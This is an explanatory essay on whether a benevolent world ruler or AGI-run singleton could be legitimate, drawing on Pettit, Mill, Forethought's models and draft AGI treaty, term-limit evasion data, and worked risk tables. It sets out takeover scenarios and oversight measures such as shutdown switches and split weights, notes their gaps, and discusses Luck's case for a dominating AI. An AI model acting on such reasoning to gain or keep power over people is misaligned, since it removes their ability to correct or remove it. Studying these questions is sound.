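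Laws can restrict people without dominating them. If you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and ask him to return it only with 24 hours' notice, he restricts you on your own terms when he refuses you a drink tonight. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, thinks a state's laws can be acceptable in a similar way if citizens share control of the state equally enough. People who object to a new prison near their homes should have good reason to think they were just unlucky and that the decision didn't depend on officials' ill will. A kind ruler might choose the site just as fairly, but the residents could not have made him do so.

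*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that by Pettit's standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Equal control would be hard to arrange, since people may struggle to challenge a decision they cannot understand.

### Is safety worth more than freedom?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to the argument that nobody should want even a friendly superintelligence, because people would live as its pets. He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people plan to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. An AI that dominated people could stop them, while one that could never act against human interests would have to let them go ahead. Luck thinks the future with the dominating AI is clearly better. He adds that the argument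 about pets would also give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, however good God might be.

Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons. His example makes this easy to accept, because he stipulates that the AI is right to step in. He isn't confident that a real superintelligence would deserve such power. But if a ruler is good, Luck has a strong case that other values can sometimes outweigh non-domination. Pettit accepts that non-domination is not the only value, though he thinks it may be the only one that a theory of the just state needs.

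Extinction would also end everybody's freedom. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, describes the argument that even a small chance of existential catastrophe could outweigh political liberty. How much risk would justify giving up liberty depends on how bad domination is. Suppose that living under a kind ruler whom nobody can remove makes the future 10% less valuable than a free one, and that his rule eliminates the risk of extinction. Accepting him is better than staying free if that risk was 20%, since 0.9 is more than 0.8, but worse if it was 5%, since 0.9 is less than 0.95.

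The enormous number of people who might live in the future doesn't change this comparison. A larger future population makes extinction worse, but it also means more people would live without freedom.

Even where safety justifies some domination, it does not justify every kind. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must dominate their children to care for them properly, but should do so as little as they can. By the same reasoning, a ruler who needed to inspect laboratories to prevent a plague would not gain the right to control religion or marriage.

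### Would a powerful majority dominate people too?

Pettit relies on the people to restrain the state by voting, protesting and, as a last resort, rebelling. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, objects that people strong enough to resist a state are also strong enough to crush any individual. If so, everyone is always at somebody's mercy, and a kind world ruler would not deprive people of the freedom Pettit defends, because they could not have had it anyway.

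Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. No master can overpower him alone, but any two can together. If one master is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave plainly depends on both of them staying kind. Now suppose the hostile master becomes kind as well. Any two of the three could still join forces against the slave, so he would still be wise to keep them happy. Simpson concludes that they still dominate him.

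He gives the example of a Dalit, a member of India's lowest caste group, who draws water from a village well. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Suppose everyone in the village now sincerely rejects the caste system. The man is much safer, but only the villagers' convictions protect him, and Pettit says a master's good intentions are not enough to make a slave free.

Pettit replies that the people can act as a team only on plans they already share, such as those for elections and protests. Drivers can avoid collisions together because they all know the rules of the road, but those rules give them no shared plan for attacking cyclists. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that the people could harm someone just by ceasing to restrain the state. Pettit answers that they have no shared plan for doing that either.

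This reply works better for an orderly electorate than for a village with a history of lynching, where people may already know how to act together against a Dalit. Pettit concedes in a footnote that people could organise to persecute someone, but says this is a concern only insofar as it is probable. A defender of the kind ruler could likewise say that the ruler's power to persecute someone is a concern only insofar as he is likely to use it.

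Still, a ruler with the power to harm someone only has to change his mind, while a group has to turn hostile and organise. If each of Simpson's three kind masters had an independent 1% chance of turning hostile in a given year, the chance of at least two doing so in the same year would be about 0.03%. Real majorities are less safe than this because prejudice spreads from person to person.

Simpson concludes that freedom requires civic virtue as well as good institutions. That seems right, but it is a weak reason to accept a single ruler, because citizens of a democracy depend on one another, so each has some power over the people who have power over him. Subjects who cannot remove their ruler depend on him, while he needs nothing from them.

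### Good rulers with mistaken values

In an interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said that existential risks include extinction and becoming permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state". Even a kind ruler could cause the latter by enforcing the best values of the day forever.

Wise people have often held views that later generations found terrible. Aristotle understood how anger and desire distort a ruler's judgment, but he also argued that some people are slaves by nature. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that most societies have been guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it, so ours probably is too. He notes that the Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they continued to crucify people and keep slaves.

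Williams also makes an argument that does not depend on history. Present societies could be badly wrong in many ways, for instance in how they treat animals, prisoners or people in distant countries. Suppose there are 30 such practices, each with an independent 3% chance of being a moral catastrophe. There would then be about a 60% chance that at least one of them is a catastrophe, even though each one very likely isn't. The practices are not really independent, since one mistaken principle could lie behind several of them, but the risk could still be substantial.

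The argument still has some force for people who doubt that moral views can be mistaken. People often come to regret their old values after learning more, and a ruler who fixed today's values would also prevent that kind of change.

A divided world can also keep a moral mistake going, as when many independent societies practised slavery for thousands of years. After Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, it used its navy to suppress other countries' slave trading. A world authority committed to abolition could have acted faster, but one founded in 1700 would probably have protected slavery as a form of property. Abolition grew from small groups, including the Quakers, who persuaded others that respectable opinion was wrong. A good ruler would therefore have to leave such people free to campaign, and be willing to change policy if they were right. Williams recommends treating the search for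 moral mistakes as urgent and staying flexible enough to correct them.

### Mill's case against the good despot

John Stuart Mill worried about well-meaning rulers too. His main example in *On Liberty* (1859) is Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered one of the gentlest and most just rulers in history. Yet Marcus allowed the persecution of Christians because he sincerely believed that their religion threatened society. Mill argues that anyone who thinks himself wise enough to silence an opinion he thinks false should ask whether he is wiser than Marcus. Historians disagree about how much of the persecution Marcus ordered himself.

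Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that even if a good despot managed everything perfectly, his subjects would become passive, because people have little reason to think hard about public affairs when their thoughts change nothing. People commonly said in Mill's time that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good, which he called a "radical and most pernicious misconception". He also argued that such a ruler would have to be "all-seeing" as well as good to govern well. Mill wanted everyone to have a share in sovereign power, and thought that taking part in even the smallest public function did people good.

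John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a society needs different "experiments of living". People can't always tell in advance which way of life is best, so somebody has to try an unpopular one while others watch and decide whether to copy it. One set of rules for the whole world would leave fewer experiments to learn from.

A good singleton could preserve such variety, and Bostrom thinks a machine singleton might increase it if doing so served its goals. A tolerant authority might well permit more variety than today's states, many of which suppress unusual ways of life.

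But diversity that helps a ruler achieve his goals may do little to correct them. A ruler who wants people to be well fed will notice when farmers in one province find a better way to farm, but he will not see it as a success when people in another province discover a need he has never valued. Mill's experiments would protect people from a ruler's moral mistakes only if the results could change his values or his policies. The ruler would also decide which experiments were too dangerous to allow, and in a vulnerable world some of them really would be too dangerous.

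### How many people should share power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many people should hold power if the aim is to achieve close to the best possible future. It assumes that there is a correct moral view, which few people may be strongly motivated to pursue. Its simplest model has three types of powerholder:

- **Bodhisattvas**, named after a Buddhist ideal of compassion, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings.
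- **Rivals** want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- **Easygoers** want a pleasant life for people in our own galaxy and don't much care what happens beyond it.

Resources in space are auctioned. The easygoers, who are the great majority, bid for nearby resources, so bodhisattvas and rivals can buy the distant galaxies cheaply and divide them. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal wealth, the future achieves *B* / (*R* + *B*) of its possible value. If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, it achieves roughly zero.

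Forethought illustrates this with one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people. With *N* powerholders chosen at random, the chance that at least one is a bodhisattva or a rival is 1 − 0.9998ᴺ. The two types are equally common, so the expected value is half of that. The last column of the table adds a fourth type, **destroyers**, at one in every 100,000 people. A single destroyer among the powerholders reduces the value of the future to zero.

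| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

At first, each person added to the group raises the chance that it includes a bodhisattva. Once the group almost certainly has one, more people add little value, but each still adds a small risk of including a destroyer. With the numbers in the table, the best group size is about 15,000.

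Most people are easygoers, who may be kind, but a single ruler still does badly here because an easygoer might give everyone on Earth a wonderful life and waste nearly everything else. Choosing the ruler carefully would help, but to do as well as 10,000 random people without destroyers, the selectors would have to pick a bodhisattva 43% of the time. They would also have to know the correct moral view well enough to recognise one.

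In another of Forethought's models, sharing power could help even if most people are rivals. Suppose everyone has a personal project, and values a unit spent on a shared good, such as reducing suffering, 1% as much as a unit spent on that project. A single powerholder would spend everything on the project. But if 1,000 powerholders agree to contribute one unit each, each gives up one unit and gets a shared good worth ten units to them. The deal breaks even with 100 powerholders. If people value the shared good only a millionth as much as their own projects, breaking even takes a million powerholders.

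Forethought also expects powerholders to think better when equals disagree with them. A lone dictator may hear only flattery, so most of this benefit comes from moving from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred. Enlarging the group further, up to about 10,000, also makes it more likely to include someone who searches unusual moral views for insights the others missed.

Forethought combines these models and arrives at 10,000 to a million powerholders. The upper end comes from the models of bodhisattvas and shared goods, and the lower end from adding destroyers. Forethought gives destroyers less weight because it thinks one person is unlikely to be able to ruin the whole future, since the others would probably see the danger and prevent it.

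The result depends heavily on guesses about how common each type of person is. Forethought estimates that bodhisattvas could make up from one person in four to one in a million. If bodhisattvas and rivals were each one in a million, with destroyers still at one in 100,000, the best group would have about 90,000 people, and the future would achieve only 3% of its possible value. If one person in ten were a rival and one in 10,000 a bodhisattva, even a huge group without destroyers would achieve just 0.1% unless its members made deals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the more hopeful possibility that many people would come to agree on the right moral view. In that case, the number of powerholders would matter much less.

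The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random from the whole world. People who seize power together, such as the staff of one AI company, would be much more alike, so 100 of them might add little more diversity than one.

Ten thousand people would be about one in 800,000 of the world's population, and by Pettit's standard they could dominate everyone else as completely as a king could. Forethought's calculations leave out this unfairness and the tendency of power grabs to favour bad people. Its best guess is that the ideal number of rulers is higher than its models suggest. The models are therefore better evidence against rule by one person or a small clique than for any particular number.

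### Could consent make such rule legitimate?

If people voted to create a world authority, it would have a much better claim to rule than a conqueror has, but their vote alone wouldn't keep them in control of it. The owner of the drinks cabinet stays in control because he can get his key back from his friend. If he told his friend never to return it, he would have consented just as freely but lost control for good.

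A vote for permanent rule would also leave out most of the people it affected. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, 130 billion people would be born under that rule over the next thousand years. Even if 90% of today's eight billion people agreed to it, 800 million would live under it against their will, with nowhere else to go. Existing states do not have everyone's consent either. Pettit accepts that people today have no choice but to live under some state, but he asks that citizens be able to keep influencing and contesting what their own state does.

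Superior knowledge is another possible basis for legitimacy. The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised this idea, which he called guardianship, partly because he doubted that any group of people could know enough to deserve such power. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that a superintelligence might know enough, so Dahl's objection may depend on human limitations. Pettit's objection does not depend on them, because a ruler who always knows which option is best for you can still take away the others.

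A ruler could instead govern as a trustee, who holds power only for the benefit of others. Some legal scholars have extended this idea to international law. But people can safely rely on trustees because courts can examine what they do and remove them. If a trustee were so much more capable than everyone else that nobody could check its work, its good conduct would depend entirely on its own choice.

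Kolodny's theory is more favourable to a good ruler. He thinks people mainly have a claim not to be another person's inferior, and that officials can hold great power without making others inferior if they use it only for impersonal reasons, obey their own rules, answer to citizens and give everyone an equal chance to influence decisions, though he leaves open whether equal influence is necessary. Pettit says it is unclear whether somebody has to enforce these conditions or officials can choose to follow them. If choosing is enough, a benevolent world ruler could meet most of them, although it is hard to see how such a ruler could answer to people who had no power over him.

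Much of the problem would be solved if each generation voted on whether to keep the authority, and the rulers stepped down if they lost. People born after the founding would get a say, and a moral mistake would be easier to undo. But the rulers would then hold power that others could take away, and their subjects would no longer have to rely on them to stay good.

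## Could a world authority be limited, and when would it be worth the risk?

People could dismiss a world authority only if enough power stayed outside it, but an authority too weak to overrule its strongest members could not disarm them. Several designs try to meet both requirements.

| Design | Power it needs | Main check on it | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World federation | Enough force to hold its members together | Member states keep their own police, taxes and courts | The centre takes over the members' powers, or members secede and start a war |
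| Mutual restraint without a ruler | Inspectors whom every state admits | States watch one another, and none commands the rest | A major power refuses to join, or leaves |
| Authority over a few technologies | Access to every site that could make the weapons | It has no say over anything else | It misses a hidden weapon, or its list of technologies keeps growing |
| Authority with a fixed term | Whatever the emergency requires | A date on which its power ends | It stays |

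### Sharing power among states

In a world federation, a central government would deal with war and a few other matters and leave the rest to its members. The hard part is deciding who should hold powerful weapons. Members that kept them could fight one another or the central government. But if only the central government had them, the members' rights would last only as long as its soldiers respected them.

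The political theorist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* that security and liberty now require a world government based on mutual restraint. Inoguchi (2008), in a review of the book, explains that Deudney adds a third kind of order to anarchy, where nobody has authority, and hierarchy, where some command others. Deudney calls it "negarchy", an order in which the parties restrain one another. According to Craig's summary of the argument in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, a world government would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out the military machinery that ordinary states build against such enemies, and it would then lack the means to oppress people.

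Deudney's historical example in *The Philadelphian system* (published online in 2009) is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The states had their own militias, and just before the Civil War the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers. The Union kept the peace between its members for more than seventy years. Then eleven states seceded, and the resulting war killed more than 600,000 people and left a stronger central government. The Union therefore suffered both failures in the table.

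In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) discusses how mutual restraint could apply to nuclear weapons. The main American and Soviet treaties limited missiles and aircraft more than warheads, and he thinks a complete ban on ballistic missiles deserves more attention. Without missiles that can reach any city within an hour, leaders would have more time to stop a war. He also describes Jonathan Schell's idea that states without bombs would still deter one another, with no need for a ruler, because each could build them again. Deudney adds that nuclear arsenals have made governments more secretive and less accountable, so disarmament might lower the risk of tyranny as well as war.

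Craig doubts that such a system could stay free of hierarchy. Bombs are small and easy to hide, so an agency that reliably disarmed every nuclear state and kept them all disarmed would need much of the power of a state. Craig also thinks only the United States could lead the effort, and that Russia and China would reject the result as American rule. If they stayed out, the remaining members would have to keep their own nuclear weapons under central command, which is roughly the present situation.

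Recent history supports Craig on this point. Deudney himself reports that arms control has been unravelling since about 2000, partly because the United States withdrew from several landmark treaties. He blames governments for abandoning measures that worked. That may be fair, but a system without a ruler cannot make governments resume them.

### An authority over a few technologies

A world authority could instead have complete control over one or two dangerous technologies and no power over anything else. The American proposals of 1946 began with a plan of this kind for atomic energy. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed setting up international inspection and gradually handing American atomic materials, facilities and knowledge to a United Nations commission. The Baruch Plan, which followed, would have delayed the handover until inspection was complete everywhere and let the Security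 Council punish violators without any country having a veto.

Stalin expected Americans to dominate the agency, and American leaders feared a secret Soviet bomb. Craig quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not enough. The problem grows with more countries. If each of today's nine nuclear-armed states had an independent 1% chance of successfully hiding a few bombs, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one had done so.

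The narrow mandate would still leave the agency far fewer ways to abuse people. It could enter uranium plants, but it could not tax people, censor newspapers or arrest critics. The agency would be even safer if it dismantled the weapons it collected.

Enriched uranium suits this design fairly well because it is rare and has few other uses, but biology and computing don't, because hospitals, farms and offices depend on them. Each new discovery would give the agency a reasonable argument for extending its list. AGI would be the hardest case, since an agency that controlled a machine able to do nearly any intellectual task would control much more than one technology.

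### How an AGI project could become a world government

A world authority might emerge without anyone having planned it. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence quickly, the board might control machines that could run almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage rival projects. Nobody could force the board to give this power back, though it could choose to.

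They think this is plausible enough to plan for, though it depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how few organisations take part. Other governments might also threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make computer chips, until the leader shared its AI. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state starts out much stronger and can take it over.

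MacAskill and Hadshar offer several preferences, which they hold weakly:

- **A government should lead the project.** Democratic governments have experience of political power and a better claim to it than companies have.
- **Several governments should share control**, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian.
- **The members should be democracies.** They doubt that the United States would accept a worldwide vote. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries likeliest to join.
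- **The arrangement should be temporary**, because people will design a better one after more thought and with the help of advanced AI.
- **Each country should have a fixed share of the votes.** Otherwise a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.
- **Countries outside the project should receive large benefits** and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to attack it or to race.

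Forethought's note, published as unfinished work, argues only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more attractive than they would otherwise be. It doesn't claim that they are best overall, and it acknowledges that fixed vote shares could become badly out of proportion as populations change.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill turns these preferences into a draft treaty, though he expects many of its details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which together have less than a tenth of the world's people. MacAskill calls this arrangement unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give more than one country a say.

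The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. To keep the United States from taking over, half of the computers would be in other countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that shut the computers down. The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

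These checks are much stronger than a promise, but they have gaps. Companies could buy non-voting shares. If votes follow shares, and companies bought the whole 23% that the plan sets aside for later members, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points that carry votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Only the need for the other founders' agreement would then restrain the United States on major decisions, and the draft treaty leaves out that requirement. Splitting the weights protects an AI only while it is locked, so a government that seized a data centre where the AI was already running might not need the other founders' parts.

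### Who makes a supreme authority leave?

The draft treaty is an interim one, to be replaced by a lasting arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications system, is a precedent for this. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies signed interim agreements in 1964 that gave the United States about 60% of the votes. The agreements required new negotiations, which began in 1969. Under the terms that took effect in 1973, the American share could not exceed 40%, and an American company lost control of management.

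The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat as promised. But all sides had expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the United States was trading later influence for speed and early control. If a project reached superintelligence first, its lead might grow every month, and it would have more to lose by keeping its word. Intelsat also could never have overpowered its members. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive advantage.

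Presidents offer a larger test, because many have faced term limits. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* examined 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay, as did about half of those outside the strongest democracies. Roughly a third of the attempts failed, so around 22% of all presidents who reached their limit overstayed, and around 33% of those outside the strongest democracies.

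None of them openly ignored the constitution. Two-thirds tried to amend it. Others delayed elections, found a successor they could control, or wrote a new constitution and argued that this restarted their term count. That last method worked every time. The draft treaty is open to similar methods. Its members could move the deadline by amending the treaty with a two-thirds vote, and the interim rulers would help write the lasting arrangement, which is itself a new constitution.

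Only one court, in Colombia, stopped an attempt to evade term limits, and courts assisted in 30% of the successful attempts. Broad popular resistance defeated most of the attempts that failed. In Burkina Faso, protesters burned down the parliament building. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton, 2011) finds that leaders of established democracies nearly always respect the limits, and argues that the limits are easier to enforce because they are so clear. Both findings favour a fixed date and democratic members, but neither involves a ruler who could do without soldiers, workers and voters.

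Niccolò Machiavelli noticed that keeping other institutions in power matters as much as setting a date for emergency power to end. In *Why the creation of the Decemvirate in Rome*, a chapter of his sixteenth-century *Discourses on Livy*, he compares the Roman dictator with the Decemvirate, ten men appointed to write a law code. A dictator could act without consulting anyone, but the consuls, the tribunes and the Senate kept their authority, and he could not abolish them or make new laws. When the Romans appointed the Ten, they suspended the consuls and tribunes and allowed no appeal. The Ten became tyrants in their second year. By the traditional account, they stayed on after their term and resigned only when the soldiers and common people walked out of the city.

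Machiavelli considered even a year a long time to hold unrestricted power. By his reasoning, a temporary world authority should leave national governments, courts and armies in place so that they can enforce the deadline. But if those armies could defeat the authority, it would not be a singleton, and it might not be able to disarm a powerful member that refused to cooperate.

The deadline would be stronger if the authority's power ended by default. With an off switch, the other founders have to act in time, and a government planning a coup would try to stop them. If the AI instead stopped working each month unless six of the nine founders sent a new code, that government would have to win over or coerce five others every month. But a quarrel among the founders could then shut down the protection just when people needed it. Developers might also train the AI to refuse orders from an authority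 whose term had expired. The draft treaty has a similar provision, which would forbid making the AI loyal to any one person or country. Such training would be a safeguard only if developers could reliably control the AI's goals and the rulers could be kept from retraining it.

### Why company rules are a poor substitute

If no government steps in, a private company's rules could determine who controls the first AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that nobody has designed or tested such rules for governing political power. An AGI that obeyed the chief executive would make that person close to an autocrat. An AGI that followed the company's formal procedures would be somewhat safer, but the chief executive might deceive the board, make a deal with it or ignore it.

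Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has tried harder than most companies to divide control. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's power has no end date. Ordinary shareholders generally won't be able to change the result of any vote.

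The trust has five seats, so at most a dozen people hold nearly all the formal control. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls relying on the five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule in the company's filing about who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

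Even in an ordinary company, a board with the legal power to dismiss a popular leader may be unable to make the dismissal last. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had fired him left. An outside review concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about safety, had led to the firing, so the directors may not have deserved to win.

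Company law assumes that the government is stronger than the company. OpenAI has agreed with California's attorney general that a safety committee can halt the release of OpenAI's models, and the state can sue if the company breaks the agreement. The threat of a lawsuit would give a company no reason to comply if its AI could overpower the state.

### Armstrong's comparison

In *Singleton*, Stuart Armstrong proposes testing any of these designs by separately estimating how much a world authority would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe and how much it would increase the risk of lasting tyranny, then comparing the two.

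The test explains why Armstrong would debate government transparency only if it could change the choice. Suppose an authority would lower the risk of catastrophe this century by 8 percentage points, and people are debating whether it should work in the open.

| Tyranny risk added if open | Tyranny risk added if secretive | Does openness change the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5 points | No, either authority is worth having |
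| 10 points | 15 points | No, neither is worth having |
| 5 points | 12 points | Yes, only the open one is worth having |

Openness is better in every row, but the last row is the only one where it determines whether to create the authority. To estimate the risk of tyranny, Armstrong would build separate models of the things that make governments better or worse, fit them to the history of some countries and test them on others. He would also fix the procedures in advance so researchers could not adjust them to get the result they wanted.

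Armstrong's rule is suited to deciding whether to have a world authority. If MacAskill and Hadshar are right that an AGI project could turn into a world government without anyone deciding it should, people may instead have to choose between different authorities. Every reduction in the risk of tyranny would then be worth pursuing, including those in the first two rows.

The reduction in catastrophe risk is also uncertain, partly because civil wars could replace wars between states. If the authority in the example removed only 4 points of risk instead of 8, even the open version in the last row would not be worth having.

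### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the comparison. Suppose that without a world authority, there is a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that permanently ends free civilisation. A world authority has a 20% chance of being a permanent tyranny from the start. If it starts well, it has a 0.02% chance each year of failing irreversibly. The chance that the world is still free after *t* years is then 0.999ᵗ without the authority and 0.8 × 0.9998ᵗ with it.

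| Years | Still free without the authority | Still free with it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 78% |
| 280 | 76% | 76% |
| 500 | 61% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 65% |

The authority gives better odds only after about 280 years, because its lower yearly risk takes that long to make up for the risk of a bad start. If *s* is the chance of a bad start, *c* the yearly chance of catastrophe without the authority and *f* the authority's yearly failure rate, the waiting time is roughly −ln(1 − *s*) / (*c* − *f*). Changing just one of these numbers can change the waiting time greatly.

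| Change to the example | When the authority gives better odds |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk is 1% a year | After about 23 years |
| Chance of a bad start is 5% | After about 64 years |
| Chance of a bad start is 50% | After about 870 years |
| Authority's failure rate is 0.05% a year | After about 450 years |
| Authority's failure rate is 0.1% a year or more | Never |

In the last row, the authority starts 20% behind and never catches up, because it fails at least as often as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would occur. A failure rate of 0.02% is also very optimistic, since the empires in Arbesman's study collapsed at more than twenty times that rate. The comparison is rough because those empires had rivals, but an authority that failed as often as they did could be worth having only if the yearly risk of catastrophe was above 0.45%.

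Being able to remove a bad authority helps a great deal. If people could recover from three-quarters of both bad starts and later failures, the chance of a permanently bad start would fall to 5% and the yearly rate of permanent failure to 0.005%. The authority would then give better odds after about 54 years, and the chance of avoiding a permanent loss for a thousand years would rise from 65% to 90%. This calculation leaves out what people would suffer before they removed a bad government.

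People may recover from catastrophes too, including many that Bostrom would count as devastation. If only one in ten of the catastrophes in the example were permanent, permanent catastrophes would occur at a rate of 0.01% a year. The original authority, with its 0.02% failure rate, would then never give better odds of avoiding a permanent loss. Comparing temporary disasters with permanent tyranny makes a world authority look better than it is.

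In the example so far, permanent tyranny and extinction have counted as equally bad. To separate them, let a free world have a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, and assume that every catastrophe without the authority leads to extinction and every failure with it leads to permanent tyranny.

| Value of a permanent tyranny | When the authority has the higher expected value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (half as good as a free world) | After about 115 years |
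| 0 (no better than extinction) | After about 280 years |
| −0.5 (worse than extinction) | Between about 555 and 4,200 years |
| −1 (as bad as a free world is good) | Never |

In the third row, the advantage eventually disappears because, after enough time, both arrangements have almost certainly failed. The comparison is then between tyranny and extinction, so people who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether to create the authority. Someone has more reason to accept the risk if they think life under a tyrant is usually worth living, or that even a very stable tyranny might one day end, than if they imagine a ruler devoted to cruelty.

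A temporary authority makes more sense if the danger itself is temporary. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% for the next fifty years and then almost vanishes, perhaps because people have found good defences. Without an authority, the world has a 61% chance of getting through those fifty years safely. An authority with the original 20% chance of a bad start and 0.02% yearly failure rate raises that to 79%, provided it steps down at the end. If it is as likely to overstay as the presidents who reached their term limits, and overstaying means permanent tyranny, the chance falls to 62%, barely better than with no authority.
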